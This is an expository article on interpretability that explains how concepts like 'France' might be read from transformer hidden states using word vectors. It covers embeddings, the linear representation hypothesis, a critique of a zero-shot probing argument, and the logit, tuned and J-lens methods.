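# Reading concepts from transformer hidden states with word directions, and how far this works without labelled examples

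## How a model turns words into vectors and back

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Between the text and the probabilities, the model works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out what those vectors represent. Every model stores a vector for the word "France", and one approach treats that vector as the direction of the concept France. It then measures how strongly the vectors inside the model point in that direction while the model processes a sentence. This requires no labelled sentences about France. How far one can trust the measurement depends on which of at least four candidate vectors for "France" one uses and on how the sentence brings up France, so it helps to know where the vectors come from.

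### One prompt, from text to probabilities

Nearly all of this work concerns the decoder-only transformer, a network that computes each position in a text using only that position and the earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the internals of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The prompt "The country of the Eiffel Tower is" will serve as an example.

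A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens. The split depends on spelling and spaces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. The phrase "the token for France" is therefore slightly imprecise, because a capital letter or a leading space can make a different token with a different vector.

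The model then looks up each token in a matrix with one row per vocabulary item. The row is the token's input embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. Guha gives a range of 768 to 8,192 for $d$. The lookup ignores context, so "Tower" gets the same row in every sentence.

From here on the model only adds. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a vector and adds it to what is already there:

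$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and its value after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$. Unrolling the equation shows that a hidden state is the input embedding plus every update so far, which is how *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it. Each layer's update stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

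If the space of hidden states were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason for a single coordinate of a hidden state to mean anything. Rotation preserves angles and lengths, which is one reason researchers talk about directions.

At the last position, "is", the stream starts out with the embedding of "is" and nothing about Paris landmarks. Attention heads, several of which run side by side in each attention block, bring in material from other positions. In the notation of the primer by Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rearranged for column vectors, a head at position $i$ adds

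$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j .$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one and determine how much each earlier position $j$ contributes. The head computes them with separate matrices that compare position $i$ with position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$, the head's value-output matrix, determines what the head takes from each source and what it adds at the destination. $W_V$ maps the hidden state to a much smaller vector (often 64 or 128 numbers, according to Elhage and colleagues), and $W_O$ maps the result back to full size. The value-output matrix is the same for every sentence, but it need not preserve directions. Content that lies along one direction at "Tower" can arrive along a very different one at "is".

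The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It takes the inner product of the hidden state with each of many stored vectors and passes the results through a nonlinear function. It then uses the outputs as weights on a second set of stored vectors and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the first set as pattern detectors and the second as the values added when a pattern matches.

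Modern models normalise the hidden state before each block, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first and can add a learned offset. Both methods remove the vector's length, so the block's input depends almost entirely on the hidden state's direction.

After the last layer the model normalises once more and turns the vector back into words. It holds a second vector for every token, the unembedding vector $w_t$, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product of $w_t$ with the normalised final hidden state. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

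$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "France", "Italy" and "banana", with logits 5, 3 and 0. The probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

### Four vectors for "France"

The walk through the model has already produced several things that a paper might call "the vector for France".

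1. The **input embedding** is the row that the model looks up when "France" occurs in the text. It is the same in every context.
2. The **unembedding vector** is the one that scores "France" as the next token. It too is fixed.
3. The **hidden state at the word** is what the residual stream holds at the position of "France" after a given layer. It varies with the layer and with the text before the word. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, build their probes from the activity that the word itself produces, recorded at the outputs of single attention heads; they call "France" in this role a class token.
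4. The **unembedding vector carried back to an earlier layer** is the direction in which one would have to push a hidden state, midway through the model, to raise the score of "France" at the end.

Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ shifts the final hidden state by roughly $J_\ell\,\delta$, where $J_\ell$ is a matrix of derivatives. Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of "France" shifts by $w \cdot (J_\ell\,\delta)$, which equals $(J_\ell^{\top} w) \cdot \delta$. The carried-back vector is therefore $J_\ell^{\top} w$, and its dot product with a small change at layer $\ell$ gives the approximate change in the logit, as the dot product with $w$ does for a change in the final hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced this construction as the Jacobian lens (J-lens). Because the derivatives differ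 from prompt to prompt, the paper averages them over a thousand prompts, counting effects on the current position and on all later ones.

These four vectors need not be parallel, and there are good reasons for them to differ. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies input embeddings directly by unembedding vectors. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. The input embedding of "Barack" should therefore have a large inner product with the unembedding vector of "Obama", but it need not match the unembedding vector of "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this direct path. Despite its name, the unembedding matrix does not have to invert the embedding matrix.

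Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the input embedding of a token such as "France" is, on average, nearly at a right angle to the same token's unembedding vector. The cosine between the two averages 0.012 in the version of OLMo-1B that stores the two matrices separately, and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.) The two sets of vectors are still related, since a linear map fitted from one to the other raises the averages to 0.574 and 0.518 respectively.

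The question doesn't arise in models with tied embeddings, which use a single matrix for both jobs, so that the input embedding and the unembedding vector of "France" are the same vector. GPT-2 has tied embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In the untied 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two matrices make up over 73% of all parameters.

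In a tied model, the vector for a word such as "France" serves mainly to predict the word as output, and less to represent it as input. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied training run of OLMo-1B with an untied one, again after fitting a linear map, and found the tied matrix closer to the untied output matrix (0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). They attribute this to the output side's training signal, which they say dominates early in training, and scaling up the input side's signal did reduce the bias towards the output matrix. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, which slightly weakens the comparison, but GPT-Neo and Pythia show the same pattern.

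The hidden state at a word also changes from layer to layer. In the first layers it encodes little beyond the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it has to predict the next one. In "France is", for example, the final hidden state at "France" should give a high score to "is" and need not give one to "France". The choice of layer to record from therefore matters a great deal. At the final layer, the carried-back vector is the same as the plain unembedding vector, because there are no later layers to carry it back through. The logit lens, an older method, in effect treats the two vectors as the same at every layer.

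The idea that the geometry of word vectors captures meaning is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in word2vec, a set of vectors trained from text alone, king − man + woman is close to queen. This arithmetic works only roughly in current models. Guha finds "queen" among the 40 nearest input embeddings, but not first. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau get country–capital analogies right at best about half the time from the raw hidden states of Llama-2-7b.

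### How to measure along a direction

Every method here comes down to an inner product: multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Let a hidden state be $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and let the direction for France be $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then

$$h \cdot d = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.8 .$$

Because $d$ has length 1, the inner product of $h$ and $d$, 2.8, is also the projection of $h$ onto $d$, which is the signed length of the part of $h$ that lies along $d$. Subtracting that part, $2.8\,d$, from $h$ leaves $(0.32, 1, -0.24)$, which has an inner product of zero with $d$. The cosine is the projection divided by the length of $h$, which is 3, giving 0.93. Doubling $h$ doubles the projection to 5.6 but doesn't change the cosine, because the cosine depends only on the direction of the hidden state, while the projection also depends on its length.

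We can count France as present whenever the projection exceeds a threshold, say 2. Saurez and colleagues define detection this way, "for an appropriate threshold". But if Italy has the direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the same hidden state projects onto it with 2.2, which is also above the threshold. This happens because the two directions share their last coordinate, which we can think of as "being a country". Ranking the candidates by projection still puts France first and needs no threshold, but some candidate always comes first, even when the sentence has nothing to do with any of them.

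Models differ in how large a cosine must be to be meaningful. Guha computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in dozens of models. In one group, mostly larger models, the values cluster tightly around zero, and the pairs that stand out are related words such as "cat" and "cats". In the other group, nearly all of which are tied models, the average cosine is between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the model. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore stand out in the first group but could be ordinary in the second.

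### What zero-shot leaves out

The usual way to find a concept in hidden states is to train a probe. One labels sentences as about France or not, records their hidden states, and fits a simple function, usually $v \cdot h + b$, whose sign separates the two groups. The fitted $v$ is also a direction, but it comes from the labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without labels to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Someone then has to find out what each direction stands for.

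A zero-shot reading takes $d$ from the word, without labelled examples or fitting. Someone still has to supply the list of candidate words and pick a layer, a head and perhaps a threshold. If they pick the setting that scores best on labelled prompts, the reading depends on labels again. The accuracies that Saurez and colleagues report for their zero-shot probe are those of the best single attention head, so the choice of head depends on labels even though the direction doesn't.

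The difficulty of the task depends on how directly the prompt refers to the concept. "She lives in France" names the concept, France. "The French Republic" paraphrases it, and knowing the language is enough to connect the two. "The country of the Eiffel Tower" implies it, and making the connection requires a fact about the world. Saurez and colleagues use prompts of this third kind, such as, for the concept "apple", a description of the fruit linked to Newton's discovery of gravity. "I went to Paris" is less direct still, because the sentence describes a trip and France is only the destination.

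These cases differ as evidence because the residual stream is a sum. When a prompt names France, the input embedding of "France" is one of the terms in the sum at that position, so a high reading along that embedding may show only that the word is there. "Paris" is an intermediate case, because its embedding may lean towards that of "France" before any layer has run. In "The country of the Eiffel Tower is", no token contributes the embedding of "France", so a strong France component at the last position more likely comes from the layers. But "France" is also the likely next token, so the model may represent the country the sentence is about, or may only be about to produce the word.

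## Why a word's vector might point at its concept

Reading the concept France with the vector for "France" works only if the model represents the concept along a fixed direction and the word's vector points roughly the same way. The claim that concepts have fixed directions, called the linear representation hypothesis, has a precise formulation and a fair amount of experimental support. The claim about the word's own vector is harder to support. Saurez and colleagues try to prove it from the transformer's architecture, but they assume much of what they set out to prove.

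### Concepts as differences between words

"Linear representation" has at least three meanings, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It can mean that pairs such as "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen" differ by roughly the same vector, that a linear probe can measure a concept, or that adding a vector to a hidden state changes a concept in the output (steering). Park and colleagues define concepts in a way that lets them prove how these meanings relate.

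They define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays fixed. The concept male⇒female, for example, turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently of each other. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no word can be French and Russian at once.

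A concept $C$ has a direction $u_C$ among the unembedding vectors if every such pair of words differs by a positive multiple of $u_C$:

$$w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}} = \alpha\, u_C, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

The multiple $\alpha$ may differ from pair to pair. This direction measures the concept, and the reason is a short calculation. If $h$ is the normalised final hidden state, the softmax formula gives

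$$\log \frac{p_{\text{queen}}}{p_{\text{king}}} = (w_{\text{queen}} - w_{\text{king}}) \cdot h = \alpha\, u_C \cdot h .$$

If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the inner product of the hidden state with $u_C$ determines the odds between them. The same direction works for the French pair "roi" and "reine". A trained probe for gender could learn to react to French if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men. $u_C$ avoids this problem because it comes from word pairs that differ only in gender.

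Steering requires a direction in the space of hidden states. Park and colleagues take pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The concept $C$ has a direction $v_C$ if, for every such pair, the difference between the final hidden states is a positive multiple of $v_C$. They prove that $v_C \cdot u_C > 0$, and that $v_C \cdot u_Z = 0$ for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $C$. In this example, adding $v_C$ to a hidden state therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't change the odds of "King" over "king".

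Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was how common a word is. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the two words' vectors over all word pairs but one, then projected the left-out pair's difference onto that average. For every concept except thing⇒part, the left-out pairs lined up with the average much better than random word pairs did.

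The directions also worked as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. The directions could also steer the model's predictions. After "Long live the", adding more of the male⇒female vector moved "queen" to the top of the predictions and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

All of this concerns the final hidden state, where the concept is a property of the next word. For a French passage, that state indicates French because the next word will probably be French. Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, which most methods in this field use.

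### Why an ordinary cosine can mislead

The training loss depends on a model's vectors only through the logits. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every unembedding vector $w$ by $Aw$ and every final hidden state $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$ leaves the logits the same, because $(A^{-\top}h) \cdot (Aw) = h \cdot w$. Rotations preserve the angles between vectors, but most invertible matrices change them, so the loss alone does not determine those angles.

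Suppose two concepts have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a hidden state is $(2,1)$. The readings are 2 and 1, and the cosine between the two concepts is 0. Now let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the hidden state becomes $(2,-1)$. The readings are still 2 and 1, but the cosine between the two directions is now 0.71. We can't determine from the outputs which of the two cosines is correct.

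The loss itself gives no reason to trust a cosine between two unembedding vectors, or between two hidden states. Such a cosine may still be right, because weight decay and the optimiser also shape a model's weights and may favour some coordinates over others. In the inner product of a hidden state with an unembedding vector, the effects of $A$ cancel. The probe of Saurez and colleagues multiplies two hidden-state vectors, one from the word and one from the prompt, so the effects of $A$ need not cancel.

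Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product by its meaning. A causal inner product is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal, so that gender and language, for example, stand at right angles. To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Under this assumption, together with some technical conditions, they arrive at

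$$\langle u, u' \rangle_C = u^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\, u' ,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The inverse gives less weight to directions along which all words vary a lot. Other inner products satisfy the same conditions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for preferring this one beyond its simplicity.

A small example shows how much difference this can make. Let the unembedding vectors have variance 100 along the first coordinate and variance 1 along the second, with no correlation between the coordinates. Two concepts have the directions $u_C = (10, 1)$ and $u_Z = (10, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is $99/101 = 0.98$, so they look almost identical. Their causal inner product is

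$$\frac{10 \times 10}{100} + \frac{1 \times (-1)}{1} = 0 .$$

The causal inner product also relates measuring to steering, because it gives $v_C = \mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1} u_C$. In this example, $v_C$ is $(0.1, 1)$, which is orthogonal to $u_Z$, as it should be. The ordinary cosine between $u_C$ and $v_C$ is only 0.20, even though they belong to the same concept. So a low cosine between a word's unembedding vector and a direction in hidden-state space doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

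In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. Most exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as two about verbs or two about languages.

Comparisons between trained probes run into a similar problem. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) weights the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the test data, which turns it into the correlation between the probes' readings on those data. An earlier result, which the paper extends to more models, layers and concepts, compared probes with a reference probe trained on a new kind of data. The weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would do on the new data ($R^2 = 0.98$). The method needs labels to train the reference probe.

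### From opposites to categories

"King" and "queen" differ in gender, but "France" has no single opposite that would isolate the concept in the same way, only alternatives such as "Italy" and "Spain". Later work by Park and co-authors, which *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises, represents a concept without an opposite, such as "is an animal", as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A set of alternatives becomes a polytope whose corners are the members' vectors. The polytope is typically a simplex, which has $K$ corners in $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ members, so three members form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron.

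Hierarchy shows up as orthogonality in this theory. In the toy example used earlier, France had the direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and Italy $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and the shared last coordinate stood for "being a country". The difference between them is $(0.6, -0.6, 0)$, which is orthogonal to the country direction $(0,0,1)$. Moving from Italy to France changes which country the vector represents and leaves "country" alone. (The toy uses the ordinary inner product; Park's theory uses the causal one.)

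The same geometry appears among languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the causal inner product to Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The Germanic languages form something like a simplex, roughly orthogonal to the direction for "Germanic", and similar languages lie closer together.

These shapes are weaker evidence than they look. In a space of several thousand dimensions, almost any $K$ points are the corners of a simplex, and unrelated directions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway. The pattern is meaningful only if random groups of words show it less clearly. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that found some concepts to be inherently multi-dimensional, so not every concept fits a single direction.

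If the hierarchical picture is right, the vectors for "France" and "Italy" share a component for "country", and subtracting one vector from the other removes it. Park's measurement theorem covers such differences but not a reading of "France" without a comparison.

### An argument from the architecture

Saurez and colleagues make the stronger claim that the word's own hidden state gives the direction. A paper-summary site lists their February 2026 paper under that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They start from how the parts of a transformer communicate. A head's value-output matrix $W_O W_V$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, whose rows are the unembedding vectors, are both linear maps, so any information that passes through them must be accessible through inner products.

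The argument rests on the definition of a communicable feature. A feature $f$ gives each context $c$ a value. For the feature "which country does this mean?", the contexts "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" have the same value. The feature is communicable if different contexts can express the same value and if one fixed list of weights $\varphi$, with a weight for every token in the vocabulary, satisfies

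$$\varphi^{\top} W_U\, h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c ,$$

where $g$ turns the value into a number. To tell France from Italy, $\varphi$ could be +1 for "France", −1 for "Italy" and 0 for every other token.

From here it takes only a few lines to reach the theorem that Saurez and colleagues call Invariant Subspace Necessity. Let $w_f = W_U^{\top}\varphi$. The condition then reads $w_f \cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$. If two contexts have the same value, their hidden states have the same inner product with $w_f$ and can differ only at right angles to it. Saurez and colleagues now split each hidden state into a relevant part and a remainder,

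$$h(c) = h_f(c) + \eta(c), \qquad w_f \cdot \eta(c) = 0 ,$$

and define the feature's subspace as the span of all the relevant parts. They conclude that the subspace depends on the feature and the readout, and not on any individual context. For an attention head the argument is the same with $W_O W_V$ in place of $W_U$.

Normalisation affects this only slightly. It maps a fixed direction to another fixed direction, but the size of the reading then depends on everything else in the hidden state.

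For a feature with $K$ values, Saurez and colleagues take one representative vector per value, such as the average hidden state, and subtract the overall average from each. The $K$ resulting vectors add up to zero, so the subspace they span has at most $K-1$ dimensions. For a feature with two values, the subspace has one dimension, so a single direction $d_f$ describes it.

The word enters in the last step, the Self-Reference Property. Saurez and colleagues take the token "France" to express the France feature "maximally and unambiguously". Its hidden state must then have a component along the feature's direction:

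$$h_{\text{France}} = \lambda\, d_f + \eta_{\text{France}}, \qquad \lambda \neq 0 .$$

If the remainder is small, the hidden state is roughly proportional to $d_f$, so running the word through the model and recording its hidden state gives the approximate direction.

The unembedding vectors for about 50,000 tokens cannot all be orthogonal in 4,000 dimensions. Saurez and colleagues also argue that the most efficient arrangement builds each vector from a smaller set of shared feature directions. "Cat" might contain a mammal direction and "France" a European one, and these directions would seldom interfere because few contexts are about both mammals and Europe.

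### Division modulo 97

If linear readouts force features to be linearly readable, a model with a nonlinear output layer should be able to store them another way. Saurez and colleagues tested this with division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. Their model's output layer was a multilayer perceptron, which is nonlinear, instead of the usual linear layer.

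The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its hidden states found the right answer only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give about 1%, so the hidden states still held some of the answer in linear form. In runs where the model learned a Fourier solution, which represents numbers by sines and cosines, the linear probe succeeded even though the model's head was nonlinear.

A linear output layer is itself a linear probe on the final hidden state, so if a model with such a layer answers 95% of the questions correctly, a linear probe with 95% accuracy must exist there. A nonlinear head gives no such guarantee, as the 20% result shows. The Fourier runs show that linear structure can also appear without a linear readout. Because the experiment compares output heads, it doesn't show whether the hidden state at the token "49" points along the direction for the answer 49.

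### Where the proof falls short

The definition of a communicable feature requires one readout that works in every context. If the model represents France one way when a prompt names it and another way when a prompt only implies it, there may be no single $\varphi$ that fits both. In that case the feature is not communicable and the theorem does not apply. The argument therefore assumes that "the country of the Eiffel Tower" gives the same reading as "France", which is what a user of the method wants to find out.

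Saurez and colleagues themselves use this freedom to explain why models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They treat "A predicts B" and "B predicts A" as two features with different subspaces. By the same reasoning, naming France and implying France could be two features. They also suggest that when the method classifies a prompt badly, the feature may not have reached an invariant form. That is reasonable, but it means bad results would not count against the theorem.

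There is some evidence that readouts do not always carry over from one context to another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a direction for factuality can reverse during a conversation as the model takes on a role. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the puzzle that steering with the same vector for the same concept works on some samples and fails on others. Neither result concerns countries or fruits, whose directions may well be more stable than those for truth.

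A separate problem is that the conditions Saurez and colleagues give do not determine a unique split of the hidden state, though they call it unique. For example, if $w_f = (1,0,0)$ and the hidden state is $(1,5,0)$, the relevant part and the remainder could be $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,5,0)$, or $(1,2,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, or the whole vector and zero. All three splits satisfy the equations.

The split becomes unique if we require the relevant part to be parallel to $w_f$. But then the feature's subspace is the line through $w_f$, so the theorem only recovers the readout vector already used in the definition. Without that requirement, the subspace can include every hidden state that expresses the feature, which may be most of the space.

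The dimension bound has a related weakness because it counts only the dimensions spanned by one representative vector per value, whereas the theorem defines the subspace using all contexts. Hidden states vary around their averages, and the bound does not limit the directions in which they vary.

The step from the theorem to the word is the weakest. A vector with a non-zero component along $d_f$ is approximately proportional to $d_f$ only if the remainder is small, and Saurez and colleagues support this only by saying that words like "France" primarily express one feature. In their own capacity argument, each unembedding vector combines several shared features, which counts against this claim. The hidden state at "France" also has to help predict the next word, so it contains information unrelated to the country.

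### A counterexample

Suppose the readout for a concept is $w = (1,0,0)$ and we have three hidden states: one from the word itself, one from a context that implies the concept, and one from an unrelated context. The word's direction, scaled to length 1, is $(1,5,0)/\sqrt{26} \approx (0.20, 0.98, 0)$.

| Hidden state | Vector | Reading on $w$ | Projection onto the word's direction | Cosine with the word's direction |
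|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | $(1,5,0)$ | 1 | 5.10 | 1.00 |
| Implied context | $(1,0,5)$ | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated context | $(0,3,0)$ | 0 | 2.94 | 0.98 |

The readout gives the word and the implied context the same score and the unrelated context a score of zero, as the definition requires. But the word's direction scores the unrelated context far higher than the implied one. Neither using cosines nor subtracting the average of the three hidden states before projecting changes this order.

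The second coordinate causes the trouble. It might encode, say, that the last token was a capitalised noun, which would be true of the word and of the unrelated context but not of the implied one. To see when such material matters, let $w$ have length 1, and write the word's state as $t = a_t w + \eta_t$ and another hidden state as $h = a w + \eta$, with both remainders orthogonal to $w$. Then

$$t \cdot h = a_t\, a + \eta_t \cdot \eta .$$

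The first term is the reading we want, up to scale. The second measures how much the two remainders overlap. So the word's direction can work even when its remainder is large, as long as the overlap stays about the same across contexts.

Comparing candidates also helps. Suppose $w$ reads +1 for France and −1 for Italy, and the two words have the states $(1,5,0)$ and $(-1,5,0)$. Each alone gives misleading readings, but their difference, $(2,0,0)$, is parallel to $w$. The implied context for France now scores 2 and the unrelated context 0. Choosing the best fit among several country names likewise cancels whatever the names have in common, but not other differences between them, such as which words tend to follow them.

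The size of the overlaps in a real model has to be measured, but they are unlikely to be zero. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the concepts' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that in this situation, even if a hidden state is a linear mixture of concepts, there may be no linear readout that can recover them. Recovering them then takes a nonlinear procedure that looks for a small set of active concepts.

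### What the argument still supports

If an attention head or the output layer picks up information linearly, and in the same way across contexts, a linear probe at that point can pick it up too. This is a good reason to look for linear structure in hidden states, but it is a much weaker claim than that of Saurez and colleagues, who call transformers "interpretable by design". Because the proof does not identify the right direction, the case for using the word's hidden state has to come from their classification results, which are often well above chance on implicit prompts.

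The conclusion also holds for only one readout at a time. Each attention head has its own matrix, which turns a feature's direction $d_f$ into $W_O W_V d_f$, as Saurez and colleagues note, so they take the word's vector and the prompt's vector from the same head. There is less reason to expect the conclusion to hold from one layer to the next. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* grants that layers add their outputs to the residual stream but argues that this is much weaker than linearity. Each added output is a nonlinear function of what came before, so adding a vector at an early layer need not add a corresponding vector later.

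Saurez and colleagues state two limits of their work. First, features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the part of attention that decides which positions to read from, may not be invariant in the same way. Second, they do not determine when a feature's subspace shrinks to a single direction and when it keeps several dimensions. The second limit is important here because the Self-Reference Property assumes a single direction.

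Training may supply some of the alignment between a word's vector and its concept that the architecture does not. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, a model that learns to predict the next token through a narrow bottleneck preferentially keeps directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. This would help explain why frequent, predictive concepts are easy to read and others are not. In the general case, however, the analysis identifies a whitened subspace (one rescaled by covariance, much as in Park's inner product), not the direction of an individual named concept. Yang (2026), in *Exact solutions to the dynamics of abstraction*, derives how concept directions align during training, but only for a minimal linear network, and describes the general process as poorly understood.

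## Reading hidden states with output-vocabulary directions

At the output layer, the direction for "France" is the unembedding vector that the model uses to score the word. Three methods extend this scoring to earlier layers. The logit lens applies it unchanged. The tuned lens first applies a map trained to match the model's final prediction, and the J-lens first applies the average effect that the earlier layer has on the final one. Each method takes one hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary without labelled examples, but a high score for "France" means something different in each.

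### The logit lens

A writer known as nostalgebraist published the logit lens in 2020. Its formula is the model's own last step, applied early:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. Every model already contains it and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, so the method has no parameters to fit, and a reading takes one matrix product. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the hidden state.

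The method could work because anything an early layer writes along the unembedding vector of "France" stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. But an early layer may also store France along another direction, which later layers convert to the unembedding direction.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the unembedding vectors are $(1,0)$ for "France" and $(0,1)$ for "Italy". At a middle layer, the model represents France in the second coordinate and Italy in the first, and later layers swap them. The hidden state $(1,3)$ mainly represents France, but the logit lens gives Italy a score of 3 and France a score of 1.

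In real models, the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises the evidence Belrose and colleagues gathered when they proposed the tuned lens. They found that the covariances of two hidden states differ more when more layers lie between them. They also found that logit-lens readings favour some tokens over others, and that the method fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

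### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues responded in 2023 by fitting a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training fits the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ by running the model on ordinary text and reducing the difference between the lens's probabilities at each position and the model's final ones. The usual measure of this difference is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. Training needs no labels because the model's own predictions serve as the targets.

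Each model needs its own training run. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each layer's map has almost 17 million parameters. The training text must also be chosen. *Tuned Lenses*, a public collection of 11 lenses for four models, includes several for the same model, each trained on a different corpus. Once the map is trained, a reading takes one extra matrix product.

### The J-lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the J-lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They don't train the map. They differentiate the model and average the result:

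$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \ge t}\ \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}$$

The lens applies this matrix to the hidden state before the usual output step:

$$\text{JLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The mean covers every position $t$, every target position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A token's direction at layer $\ell$ is its row of $W_U J_\ell$, which is the carried-back vector described earlier. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens reduces to the logit lens.

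In the two-coordinate example, $J_\ell$ swaps the coordinates. The direction for "France" becomes $(1,0)J_\ell = (0,1)$, and the hidden state $(1,3)$ now scores 3 for France and 1 for Italy.

The final normalisation complicates this slightly. Following *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the exact J-lens logit of token $w$ in a model with RMSNorm is

$$\frac{(J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\,u_w)\cdot h}{r(J_\ell h)} ,$$

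where $u_w$ is the unembedding vector, $\Gamma$ holds the learned constants of the normalisation, and $r$ is the root mean square of $J_\ell h$. Since $r$ is the same for every token, it never affects the ranking within one hidden state. It does affect comparisons between hidden states. The constants in $\Gamma$ change the direction itself, so the row of $W_U J_\ell$ is exact only if $W_U$ already includes them.

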